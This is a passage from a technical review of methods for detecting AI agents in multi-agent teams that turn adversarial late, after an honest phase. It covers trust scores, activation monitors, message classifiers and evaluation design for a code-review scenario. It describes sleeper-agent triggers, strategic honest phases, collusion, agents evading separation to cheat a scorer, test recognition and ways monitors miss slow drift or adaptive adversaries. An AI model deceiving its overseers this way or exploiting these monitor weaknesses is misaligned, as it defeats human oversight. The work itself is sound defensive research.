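Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, keep separate scores for five aspects of trust. The two that matter most here are epistemic trust, which measures whether an agent's claims are right, and behavioural trust, which measures whether it cooperates. Each score has a forgetting factor of 0.985 and counts a failure three times as much as a success. A low epistemic score also pulls down the scores that depend on it. With only that one dependency, the rule is

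effective behavioural trust = behavioural trust × (1 − C × (1 − epistemic trust))

where C, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the link. If behavioural trust is 0.9, epistemic trust is 0.2 and C is 0.8, effective behavioural trust is only 0.32. The system then combines all five scores with a kind of average that stays close to the lowest of them.

This combined trust score controls what the agent may do. Each permission, such as the right to change a database, has its own threshold. At every step, the system checks the score against these thresholds, withdraws a permission if the score has fallen below its threshold, and restores it if the score recovers.

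Nipu and colleagues tested the method in a numerical simulation of one agent, without a language model. At step 80, the agent's chance of passing an epistemic check dropped from about 90% to 30%, while its chance of passing a behavioural check stayed at 93%. Across 400 runs, the agent lost its high-risk permission after an average of 3.1 steps. A system that used only behavioural trust would never have withdrawn it.

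The threshold explains part of this speed. Under the published update rule, three steps lower the epistemic score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, which can reduce the combined score by no more than about a tenth. The threshold was 0.55, so the combined score can't have been much above 0.6 while the agent was still honest. An honest agent that failed two epistemic checks in a row might also have lost its permission. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents lost permission, though a temporary loss does less harm than permanent removal.

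The simulation also assumes that every aspect of trust can be checked reliably. If the company could tell right votes from wrong ones that reliably, the simpler methods from earlier sections would also catch E quickly. Separate scores are most useful to a company that would otherwise let an agent's good manners make up for its bad votes.

### Using the honest phase as evidence

A long honest phase can also make an agent easier to detect if it later turns adversarial, because a detector can use the agent's earlier behaviour as a reference for what is normal.

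SHIELD, the defence that Rostamzadeh and colleagues built against tool servers that turn adversarial, works this way. It sits between the agent and the server and learns from the server's early responses. It then checks each new response in three stages:

- A structural check looks for missing fields, empty results where there used to be data, and known signs of manipulation.
- A statistical check compares numbers, record counts and timing with their earlier ranges.
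- A language model compares the response with an honest example and the user's request.

If a check raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the response and sends the agent an error message instead. It works without access to the right answer. In the tests described earlier, it reduced the overall attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%, but the benefit varied greatly with the type of work.

| Type of work | Attack success without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
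|---|---|---|
| Browser automation | 70.6% | 26.8% |
| Financial analysis | 73.8% | 28.9% |
| Navigation | 63.7% | 50.7% |
| Code repositories | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Code repositories, the setting closest to E's, benefited least. Rostamzadeh and colleagues explain that responses about repositories are large and have many fields, which makes manipulations easier to hide and normal behaviour harder to define.

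SHIELD's effectiveness also depended on the type of manipulation. It reduced the attack success rate from 87.9% to 38.3% for reversed results and from 77.1% to 40.5% for gradually drifting figures. When the server sent genuine data about the wrong item, the rate fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%, because such data has the right form and plausible values. SHIELD could detect withheld data but not replace it.

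It also wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses on average. If these errors are independent, a server that answers 14 calls honestly has about a two-in-three chance of being flagged at least once. That would be unacceptable if each flag removed the server permanently, but blocking a single response is a smaller loss.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that a delayed attack leaves the detector's reference clean, whereas an immediate attack could contaminate it. A long honest phase may therefore make the detector more accurate while also making the receiving agent less careful. Even with a good reference, SHIELD may miss an adversary that changes its behaviour very slowly.

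The company could build a similar reference from E's first 79 reviews, recording how often E objected to a change, how often it disagreed with the other reviewers, and which kinds of flaws it usually caught. It would be a useful warning if E stopped reporting a kind of flaw it had always caught. But a bad approval would look normal by all these measures if it were written in E's usual style and honest reviewers might also have approved the change.

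### Reading the agent's internal state

The company could notice a change sooner if it could look inside the model as the model writes. AcMAS, which Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, does this by reading activations, the numbers that a model computes internally. The researchers record the activations in the model's final layer at the end of each response. They average those from known honest runs to get a reference μ, and compare each new set h with it:

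deviation = 1 − cosine similarity of h and μ

The deviation is 0 if h and μ point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. AcMAS flags the agent if the deviation exceeds 0.12. About 50 honest runs are enough to build the reference, and the check adds only 0.2% to the model's running time.

AcMAS then tries to repair the response by moving the activations towards the honest average and having the model generate it again. It moves the activations by a larger fraction if the deviation is larger.

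The tests used open-weight models. The attackers hid instructions in prompts, manipulated tool results or planted false information in agents' memories. AcMAS reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 when the agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.92 to 0.94 when each worked at its own pace. G-Safeguard, which looks for suspicious patterns in the network of messages, scored 0.69 to 0.74 with fixed rounds and 0.41 to 0.46 without them. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest behaviour.

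Repair also kept the team working in a test where five specialised agents answered questions that required several steps of research. The team delivered a final answer in 96% of runs with AcMAS, compared with 68% when G-Safeguard removed the suspects. These figures include wrong answers, but Xu and colleagues report that accuracy also recovered almost completely.

AcMAS does not count an agent's past good behaviour in its favour, so in principle it could flag E's first bad vote. The experiments do not show whether it would, because they had no honest phase and their attacks placed hostile or false material in what the agents read. Activations at the end of a response partly summarise that material, so AcMAS may have recognised the bad input rather than a decision to mislead. An agent that turns because of a trained trigger or a calculation about the last round might receive no such input.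 The probe described in the first section detected active triggers in sleeper agents, which gives some reason for optimism about detecting trained triggers.

A harmless change of task can also shift the activations. Xu and colleagues found that AcMAS performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of work until they added examples of honest behaviour, and 50 to 100 runs were enough to rebuild the reference. When the agents worked in fixed rounds, AcMAS updated the reference continuously with responses it had classified as normal. Without these updates, the F1 score in one test fell from 0.95 to 0.87. But if an agent changes slowly, the updates may shift the reference along with it and hide the change. Helm and colleagues found the same weakness in their control charts.

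### Letting another model read the messages

A company that can't read its agents' activations can still run a second model on the messages they send. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They measured its attention weights instead of asking it to judge the messages. These weights determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text.

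He and colleagues found that messages with different faults produced different patterns of attention. They trained six simple classifiers to recognise messages that were false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written, and called the resulting scores A-Trust. The training data contained more than 20,000 messages, and each faulty message had only one of these faults.

In tests with four attacks and several team structures, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of messages in ordinary work. A language model asked directly to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% and took 11.7 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 for A-Trust. A-Trust also worked when the agents ran on GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one reading their messages.

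Blocking suspicious messages made some attacks much less effective. One attack rewrote an agent's messages so that the team would refuse to do its task. In a fully connected team answering physics questions, blocking cut this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%. Another attack made an agent introduce subtle errors, which raised the team's error rate from 39.6% to 68.3%, or to 47.9% with A-Trust.

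He and colleagues also kept a record for each agent and removed any whose messages the system had flagged more than 80% of the time over the last 20 queries. This rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but the malicious agents did not begin with an honest phase. The same rule would remove E only after 17 flags in 20 tasks. If A-Trust caught 85% of its bad messages, E would reach that number by about task 99, with one task left. That would be too late to help, so the company would depend on the filter for individual messages.

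He and colleagues discuss an agent that behaves well at first to gain trust. They argue that the message filter and the record would together expose it, but they did not test this.

E's arguments would also be hard for the filter to catch. A persuasive case for a dangerous change can be relevant, clear and well written, so the company would have to rely on the classifiers for false and illogical messages. The classifier for false messages was the weakest of the six, and at its best single threshold it also flagged a third of the messages that had no factual fault. For this reason, He and colleagues sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could search the web, but a web search will rarely reveal a new flaw in a company's private code.

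### Reducing an agent's influence

The company might suspect E without being sure enough to remove it. It could then make the other reviewers give E's arguments less weight. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* uses a model of human opinion, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, to calculate how much this would help. In each round of discussion, an agent updates its opinion b as follows:

b(t + 1) = γs + (1 − γ) × [αb(t) + (1 − α) × weighted average of the opinions it hears]

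Here s is the agent's initial opinion, γ is its attachment to that opinion, and α is its resistance to changing its current opinion. The researchers found that this formula closely matched real discussions among language models, which usually settled in fewer than ten rounds.

If the honest agents have no lasting attachment to their initial opinions, a single agent that never yields eventually persuades them all. It needs neither a good reputation nor better arguments. If they do keep some attachment, the adversary gets only a share of the final average opinion. In a team of N agents who all hear one another, that share is

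1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N × (1 − ψ(1 − w)))

where w is the weight that the others give the adversary, and ψ is the part of an honest agent's final opinion that comes from the discussion. The table applies the formula to E and its four colleagues, with ψ at 0.8.

| Weight given to E | E's share of the team's final opinion |
|---|---|
| 0.40, after a long good record | 69% |
| 0.25, about the same as everyone else | 60% |
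| 0.05, after suspicion arises | 33% |
| 0 | 20%, which is E's own opinion |

Cutting E's weight to 0.05 almost halves its share, and E can still contribute if the suspicion is wrong. Making the other agents rely more on their own reading of the code also reduces E's share. With equal weights and ψ at 0.5, it would be 36% instead of 60%. However, agents that hardly listen to one another have trouble agreeing and gain less from working together.

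Lowering E's weight has no effect if all communication runs through E. In a team where four agents hear only from a central agent, an adversary at the centre has an 84% share with ψ at 0.8, whatever weight the formula assigns it. If a company makes its most trusted agent the coordinator, that agent will have the greatest possible effect if it turns adversarial late.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, also presented at ICML 2026, proposes a defence that adjusts the weight given to each agent during the discussion. It reports that this made teams more resistant to takeovers without sacrificing cooperation. But the benefit depends on lowering the adversarial agent's weight in time.

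### Access, jurors and judges

The defences require very different kinds of access, and few of the tests included a substantial honest phase.

| Defence | What the company needs | When misconduct began in the test |
|---|---|---|
| DynaTrust | Messages between agents | By turn 7 in the 100-turn run |
| *DART* | Every agent's outputs and a way to check them | Round 30 of 150 |
| Trust-gated capability control | A separate check for each aspect of trust | Step 80, without a language model |
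| SHIELD | A tool's responses, including early honest ones | After at most 14 honest calls |
| AcMAS | The agents' activations and a set of honest runs | No honest phase |
| A-Trust | Messages, plus an open model to read them | No honest phase |
| Trust-adaptive weights | Control over how much agents rely on one another | At the start of the discussion |

Xu and colleagues suggest using AcMAS where companies run open models on their own machines, often for their most sensitive work. The other methods need no access to the agents' weights, but most depend on someone or something judging the agents' work correctly.

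When the judges are members of the team, they may be compromised too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a group of hostile agents could dominate the juries in one field and approve one another's messages. DynaTrust gives the most weight to jurors with the best records, so an agent that has just turned may be among the most influential. If all the jurors run on one model with a trained trigger, the message they are judging could set off that trigger in all of them. A-Trust avoids this problem by using a model outside the team. It still caught more than 75% of malicious messages when three of the four agents were hostile.

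An honest outside judge can still miss a subtle flaw. DynaTrust starts with a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, A-Trust uses one with 8 billion, and *DART* uses GPT-4o, all far behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger judge should recognise more bad reviews, but these studies do not show how many more, because most of their attacks were cruder than a plausible argument for insecure code.

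Adversaries that know the defence and adapt to it are a largely open problem, and of these studies only *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* reports testing against them.

The defences can also make up for one another's weaknesses. The company could run a strong outside check on each of the code reviewers' approvals before it takes effect, and use E's record to decide which approvals should get a second, more intensive check. It should still send a random sample of its most trusted reviewer's approvals for that second check, because E's record is at its best just before E turns adversarial.

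## Designing an evaluation that would reveal a late turn

Suppose an agent gives the right answer in 95% of its first 90 rounds and in 40% of its last ten. Its average accuracy is

(90 × 95% + 10 × 40%) / 100 = 89.5%

A steady agent that is right 89.5% of the time has the same average as the agent that turns, so an evaluation that reports one number per episode can't distinguish them. Splitting the episode into blocks of ten rounds does. The agent that turns gets about four answers right in the last block, and a steady agent would do that badly there only about once in 5,000 episodes.

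A longer honest phase makes the turn harder to see in the average. After 990 honest rounds, the same ten bad rounds lower the average only from 95% to 94.45%. If agents A to D outvote agent E on every dangerous change, the team's decisions stay as good as before and don't reveal the turn at all.

An evaluation therefore needs the result of every round, in order, and it needs episodes in which an agent turns late. The company with the five code reviewers could build such an evaluation from its past work. It would collect a few hundred code changes for which engineers know the right vote, because they either planted a security hole or checked thoroughly that there was none. These answers should not come from the auditor that feeds the trust scores, because a vote to approve a flaw the auditor missed would then count as correct in the evaluation too. The agents also must not be able to access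 the answers, since the agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 got around their separation to cheat an automated scorer.

### When E turns

The onset is the most important thing to vary.

| Onset | What this condition measures |
|---|---|
| Never | False isolation |
| Task 1 | How well E deceives a team that has no record of it |
| Between tasks 10 and 25 | The effect of a short honest phase |
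| Between tasks 40 and 60 | The effect of a medium one |
| Between tasks 75 and 90 | The effect of a long one |
| In the last five tasks | Harm that comes too late for a trust score to prevent |

The second condition is the control missing from the tool-server experiments of Rostamzadeh and colleagues. It lets the company separate two effects of an honest phase. E's colleagues may believe it more readily, which would make bad arguments succeed more often right after the onset. The trust score may also react more slowly, which would lengthen the detection delay.

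Within each band, the company should choose the onset at random. In the trivia games that Musaffar and colleagues used, the AI assistant always turned after round 10, so a detector could get a perfect score by always raising an alarm in round 11, regardless of what the assistant did. The company should also vary which agent turns. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) chose the onset, the size of the group, the agents' names and their speaking order at random in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*.

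If every episode lasts 100 tasks, an agent that turns at task 20 leaves 81 tasks in which to catch it, and one that turns at task 80 leaves 21. Late turns would then have a lower detection rate even if the detector worked equally well on both. To avoid this, the company can continue each episode for the same number of tasks after the onset, say 40, without telling the agents how long the episode will last. The exception is the last-five condition, where the company could announce the end in half the episodes and hide it in the other half, since some models defect only when they know which round is the last.

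### Severity, stakes and late feedback

After the onset, E might vote wrongly on 20%, 40% or 90% of tasks. The 20% level needs longer episodes, because even a well-designed CUSUM test takes about 62 rounds to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. Some episodes should also contain a gradual change, or a trigger that comes and goes.

In half of the episodes, E could sabotage any change. In the other half, it would sabotage only changes to payments and passwords and review everything else properly. Its error rate would barely rise in these episodes, though each error could do a lot of damage. A detector that weights every vote equally would probably do much worse here, and an evaluation that never varied the stakes would miss this.

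Feedback should arrive immediately in some episodes and 14 tasks later in others. If the agent turns adversarial at task 80, a 14-task delay covers two-thirds of the remaining tasks.

Five onsets, three severities, two patterns of stakes and two feedback delays make 60 combinations, not counting any honest controls. The company doesn't need to run them all. It could test every onset with every severity, which gives 15 conditions, and vary the stakes and feedback delay only for one central case, such as a late onset with 40% bad votes.

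### Honest agents that look guilty

A detector can score well only because the honest agents in the test made too few errors. One control should therefore be an honest reviewer that makes as many errors in total as E, spread over the whole episode.

A second honest reviewer should have the same error pattern as E, with errors rising from 10% to 40% at task 80 because the changes become harder. A detector that receives only right and wrong votes cannot distinguish this reviewer from E. It would need the difficulty of each task or the content of the reviews.

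A third agent should drift without intent to harm, for example by growing less accurate as its conversation history gets longer. The company has to decide in advance what a good response to this agent would be. Restarting it with a fresh history may be sensible, so these cases should be counted separately from false isolations.

Mohsin and Rahman's results show how much a missing control can matter. In their main task, a committee of agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes between two options, one of which the evidence supports. Some members have a secret instruction from the start to push the other option. Earlier studies had compared colluders like these with agents that had no such instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added a control group of agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

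A published monitor that reads the agents' activations scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, where guessing scores 0.5. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, the activation monitor described earlier, and their version flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. These flags have some value, since a company may well want to know that one of its agents has been told to collude. But an agent that refuses has done nothing wrong, so isolating it would be a false isolation.

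A new probe, trained with refusers among its honest examples, separated the two groups perfectly. But its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the researchers removed the secret instruction and the sentence telling refusers they had declined from the context, so the probe had mostly been relying on the prompt's text.

In a cleaner comparison, every agent received the same prompt and chose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 without access to the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision. The probe was still a weak alarm, catching 45% of the attempts at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest episodes.

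For the code reviewers, the matching control is an agent that reads a poisoned document at task 80 and ignores it.

### Two continuations of one run

For the cleanest comparison, the company runs the team honestly up to task 79 and saves everything, including messages, memories, trust scores and the state of the code. It then continues from that point twice with the same tasks. E turns in one continuation and stays honest in the other. Any difference between them comes from the turn or from chance, and repeating each continuation several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

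How the company makes E turn depends on the cause it wants to study. It can add planted content or a tampered tool to only one continuation. A model with a trained trigger has different weights from a model without one, even during the first task, so the company should use the triggerable model in both continuations and supply the trigger in only one.

Such pairs also expose faulty test data. No detector should be able to distinguish the two runs before the onset. If one can, the data contain a clue that would not be present in a real late turn. Mohsin and Rahman follow this principle by giving colluders and honest agents identical inputs until the onset.

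Information from after the event needs the same care. In their committees, a simple rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A detector for E should see only what the company would know when it has to decide, not a bug report filed a week later.

### Trust No Tool

In the largest test with matched pairs, *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) study a malicious tool that behaves plausibly while an agent tries it out and does harm only in the final call. They took 1,753 tasks from five existing test suites and wrote a malicious and a safe version of each situation, keeping the task and interface the same. After checking and repair, the benchmark contains 1,970 episodes.

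Each malicious tool has a hidden rule for when it turns harmful. In one example, a web-search tool turns harmful if the final call exports the results, switches off both cross-checking and citations, and requests either the latest results or the top ten. The matched safe call leaves cross-checking and citations on and exports nothing.

In every episode, the agent first asks the tool for an ordinary response. It then checks whether the tool returns the right object with the right checksum, a short code that reveals altered data. Third, it tests the tool's consistency in a sandbox. After these three calls, a defence receives the record and the proposed final call, and must either execute the call or reject it.

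Two people independently checked every pair for realism, correct labels and obvious clues. They agreed on whether to keep a pair 94.7% of the time. Yan and colleagues rewrote the flawed pairs and dropped those the checkers could not agree on. They also kept all variants of the same case together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

Their main measure penalises both kinds of error:

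score = max(0, 100 − 2 × malicious calls accepted − 1.5 × safe calls rejected)

where both quantities are percentages. A defence that accepts everything scores 0, and so does one that rejects everything.

| Defence | Malicious calls accepted | Safe calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained for this task | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| Simple text classifier with the same input | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
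| GPT-5.4 as an untrained judge | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Keyword rule | 93.3% | 1.5% | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score but fail in opposite ways, which is a good reason to report the error rates next to any combined score, as Yan and colleagues do. The 84.2 is an average over five divisions of the data, with results ranging from 60.8 to 100.

A further experiment shows why the history matters. Yan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on different parts of the record.

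| What the model saw | Malicious calls rejected | Safe calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Final call only | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| Three earlier calls only | 87.2% | 41.1% |
| Both | 95.4% | 18.8% |

When the model saw only the final call, it rejected nearly everything, so the matched safe calls worked as intended. The second row reveals a weakness in the design. A model that saw only the three earlier calls would have rejected malicious and safe tools equally often if both kinds had behaved identically during those calls. The gap of 46 points means that many malicious tools showed detectable signs before the final call. In a worked example in the paper, both consistency checks report a changed checksum. *Trust No Tool* therefore tests whether a defence can combine early warning signs with a suspicious final action, while an agent like E may give no early signs.

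Every episode has three probes, so the harmful call always comes fourth. Yan and colleagues chose three after a trial in which GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, accepted every call after one or two probes. After three, the judge blocked 56.5% of the malicious calls and rejected 29.4% of the safe ones. Each episode has only one decision, so there is no detection delay to measure. The results also don't show the effect of false rejections over a long run. If a judge rejected 5% of safe calls and its errors were independent, an honest tool would have a 64% chance of at least one rejection in 20 calls.

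### Keeping cases out of tuning

If a detector's threshold is tuned on the test episodes, its results on them give little evidence of how well it would work on new ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a set of 21 attack scenarios for agents, has ten more that are used only for development. The code-review company could tune its detector on onsets before task 60 and on one kind of sabotage, such as missing input checks. It would save the later onsets, other kinds of flaw and at least one model family for the final test.

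Defences often perform worse on unfamiliar cases. Yan and colleagues' defence accepted only 2.4% of malicious calls to tools from families absent from its training, but it rejected 25.5% of safe ones, and its score fell to 56.9. Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold chosen to guarantee a certain false-alarm rate no longer did so when the prompts were worded differently. The company may therefore isolate far more honest agents than it expects if it uses a threshold set in the laboratory.

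### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it for E |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | Tasks from onset to alarm, for every episode, with undetected cases included |
| Harm before isolation | Bad changes that went live, weighted by how serious they were |
| False isolation | Share of honest episodes in which the company isolates an honest agent |
| Recovery | Tasks until the team does as well as in the paired honest run |
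| Accuracy by round | Share of correct votes at each distance from the onset |

The last measure counts tasks from the onset rather than from the start of the episode. With random onsets, a plot by task number would mix honest and turned agents at every point, so a sharp drop would look gradual.

A detection rate doesn't measure how quickly a detector catches a turned agent. Two detectors might both catch 90% of turned agents within the 21 tasks after task 79, but one might take three tasks on average and the other 18. If 40% of E's votes are bad, E casts about one bad vote before the faster detector catches it and about seven before the slower one does.

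An average detection delay can mislead if it leaves out missed cases. Suppose one detector catches 20% of turned agents after two tasks on average and misses the rest, while another catches all of them after eight. The first has the shorter average delay if only caught cases count, but if each miss counts as the full 21 tasks, its average rises to 17.2, compared with 8 for the other. A curve showing the share of turned agents still active after each task is better still, because a few slow cases can dominate an average. In Nipu and colleagues' simulation, the median delay was 2 steps, while the average was 3.1.

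An alarm before the onset should count as a false isolation, never as an early success. A detector that raises an alarm at random on 5% of tasks has a 99% chance of raising at least one in 100 tasks, so it would look nearly perfect if any alarm in an attacked episode counted as a detection. In 98% of episodes, it would have flagged E during the 79 honest tasks before the onset.

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies attacks whose parts become harmful only once the system assembles and executes them. It examines whether a warning leaves time to abort before that point, and how often safe runs trigger false alarms. For E, the company should record whether each alarm came before or after the bad change went live.

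After E is gone, its arguments may remain in the other agents' memories and its approved changes may remain in the product. Recovery is easy to overlook because the episode seems to be over by then. Yang and colleagues note that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

An evaluation needs to define its attack success rate. Yang and colleagues found 13 works that compute one, which count different events. If E casts eight bad votes and each has an independent 10% chance of getting a dangerous change approved, its success rate is 10% per vote but 57% per episode.

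### How many episodes

Suppose the company wants to know whether one detector has an average delay of 10 tasks and another 15. The answer depends on how much the delay varies between episodes. Assume a standard deviation of 10 tasks, which is roughly what a CUSUM test gives when the error rate rises from 10% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives

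episodes per detector = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 5² ≈ 63

The number falls to 16 if the standard deviation is 5 and rises to about 141 if it is 15. Ten episodes would show very little unless the delays hardly varied.

The company can run both detectors on the same recorded episodes, which reduces the number needed because some episodes are hard for any detector. If the two delays have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 episodes are enough for each combination of onset and severity, or 480 for all 15. The formula assumes that delays are roughly normally distributed, but real delays are skewed and cut off when the episode ends. The company should therefore run a small pilot first and treat these numbers as a minimum.

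Recorded episodes show when each detector would have raised its alarm, but they don't show what would have happened next, because isolating E changes the rest of the run. To measure harm and recovery, the company has to restart the episode from the point of the alarm and let the team continue without E.

Rare false isolations take the most runs to detect. If none occur in 30 honest episodes, the true rate could still be almost 10%. If none occur in 300, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 honest episodes without a false isolation.

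Saved states reduce the number of tasks the company has to run. Five continuations from one 79-task beginning take 184 tasks in total, compared with 500 for five full episodes. But the continuations share most of their history, so they are not independent, and the company also needs many different beginnings.

Replacing the language model with a simple program can also save computation. Helm and colleagues did this to run three scenarios 100 times each: no adversary, a fast attack and a slow attack. Their program repeats a correct answer if it has one and passes on an adversary's answer 80% of the time, because real models had done so about that often. The agents' accuracy over time nearly matched that in runs with real models. This method works when agents mostly copy stored answers, but a program this simple would not reproduce an argument that persuades four code reviewers.

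### What existing tests cover

| Test | When misconduct begins | Honest comparison | Record built up first | What it reports about delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, DynaTrust | Triggers scattered among ordinary tasks | Ordinary tasks | Little | One 100-turn example |
| *DART* | Round 30 of 150 | 19 honest agents in the same team | 29 rounds | Delay for each adversary, and averages |
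| Nipu and colleagues | Step 80 | A system that looks at behaviour alone | 79 steps, simulated | Mean and median |
| Rostamzadeh and colleagues | A fixed or random call, the 15th at the latest | Honest responses | Up to 14 calls | Mainly success rates |
| Musaffar and colleagues | Round 11 of 25 | Earlier rounds of the same assistant | 10 rounds | Accuracy by number of rounds seen |
| Helm and colleagues | Round 400, fast or slow | Runs without an adversary | About 400 rounds | Probability of detection |
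| Ebrahimi and colleagues | First question | Teams without credibility scores | None | Score curves |
| Yan and colleagues | Fourth call | A matched safe tool | Three calls | None, since there is one decision |
| Mohsin and Rahman | Round 1, 2 or 3 of 4, at random | Refusers and other honest look-alikes | Up to two rounds | Share caught in the onset round |

None of the nine tests combines a random onset, a long honest phase, matched honest agents and a full distribution of delays. The tests with the longest honest phases all use a fixed onset, and those with the most careful controls have episodes too short for an agent to build up much of a record.

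In Musaffar and colleagues' data, the assistant turned adversarial in all 25 teams, so the false-alarm rate over a full honest game is unknown.

Other evaluations do not test how behavior changes over time. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a monitor for a team of three travel-planning agents. The researchers tested it on single messages and short conversations and did not cover collusion between agents. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared their benchmark with eight others for tool servers. By their assessment, none systematically puts an honest phase before the attack, and only one, MCP-SafetyBench, includes a scenario in which a tool changes after approval.

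Yang and colleagues' review covers 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, the agents stay the same throughout a run, so a new agent never has to earn trust and a replacement never takes over. Forty of the 44 record individual messages, actions or complete runs, which is enough detail to compute a delay if the runs contained a late onset. The review's table has columns for each work's adversary, risks and type of comparison, but none for when the attack begins or how long detection takes, so readers can't tell from the review how many of the works include a late turn.

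### From the test to real work

In most of these experiments, the adversary misbehaves because a prompt or a program tells it to. A monitor may then learn to recognise the instruction, as Mohsin and Rahman showed. They also trained the hidden goal into some agents' weights, so no prompt mentioned it. Probes trained only on instructed agents still scored 0.995 on these agents. This is encouraging, although the probes may have detected some other trace of the training.

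A scripted adversary doesn't react to the defence either. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Das and colleagues, who warned colluding agents that a probe was watching them. After the warning, the probe caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold, though its ability to rank them above honest agents hardly changed. The company should therefore test its defence at the exact threshold it plans to use, against an adversary that knows about the defence.

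In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a language model writes each attack live. The researchers then replay successful attacks unchanged to see whether they work again on the same model and whether they transfer to other models. But by default, the defending agent starts every contest in a fresh session, so the attacker has no record of good behavior to exploit. The software allows other starting states, so an evaluator could add an honest phase before the attack.

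Short episodes are likely to make slow defences look better than they are, because some trust scores react more slowly the longer an agent has been honest. The company should run tests with honest phases at least as long as those it expects in real use.

Many of the results also come from old or small models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' tests. With newer models, E would argue more convincingly, but its colleagues would also find more flaws in its arguments, and the old experiments can't show which effect is larger. The company should therefore rerun its evaluation whenever it changes a model. Yang and colleagues recommend recording the model, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the program that judges success. Of the 44 works they reviewed, 32 give information about the models and only 18 give the exact number of agents.

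The hardest problem is a model that recognises the test. A sleeper agent that turns only when it sees a sign of real deployment would review all 100 tasks honestly, and another thousand test tasks would not expose it. Recognition can distort the results even when the company makes E turn on purpose. If agents A to D think they are being tested, they may read E's arguments with more suspicion and seem harder to deceive than they are in ordinary work.

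Realistic material makes the reviewers less likely to recognize the test. The company can use real past changes with the usual tools and instructions, and avoid any wording that suggests an exam. It can also ask a separate model to guess which transcripts come from tests. If that model guesses well, the reviewers could probably tell too.

It can also put a few test changes with known holes into the reviewers' ordinary queue, with software preventing them from going live. At a rate of one in 20, E would see about five in 100 tasks. That is too few to tell when a turn began within one episode, but over months these changes would show whether the reviewers miss more holes in real work than they did in the test.
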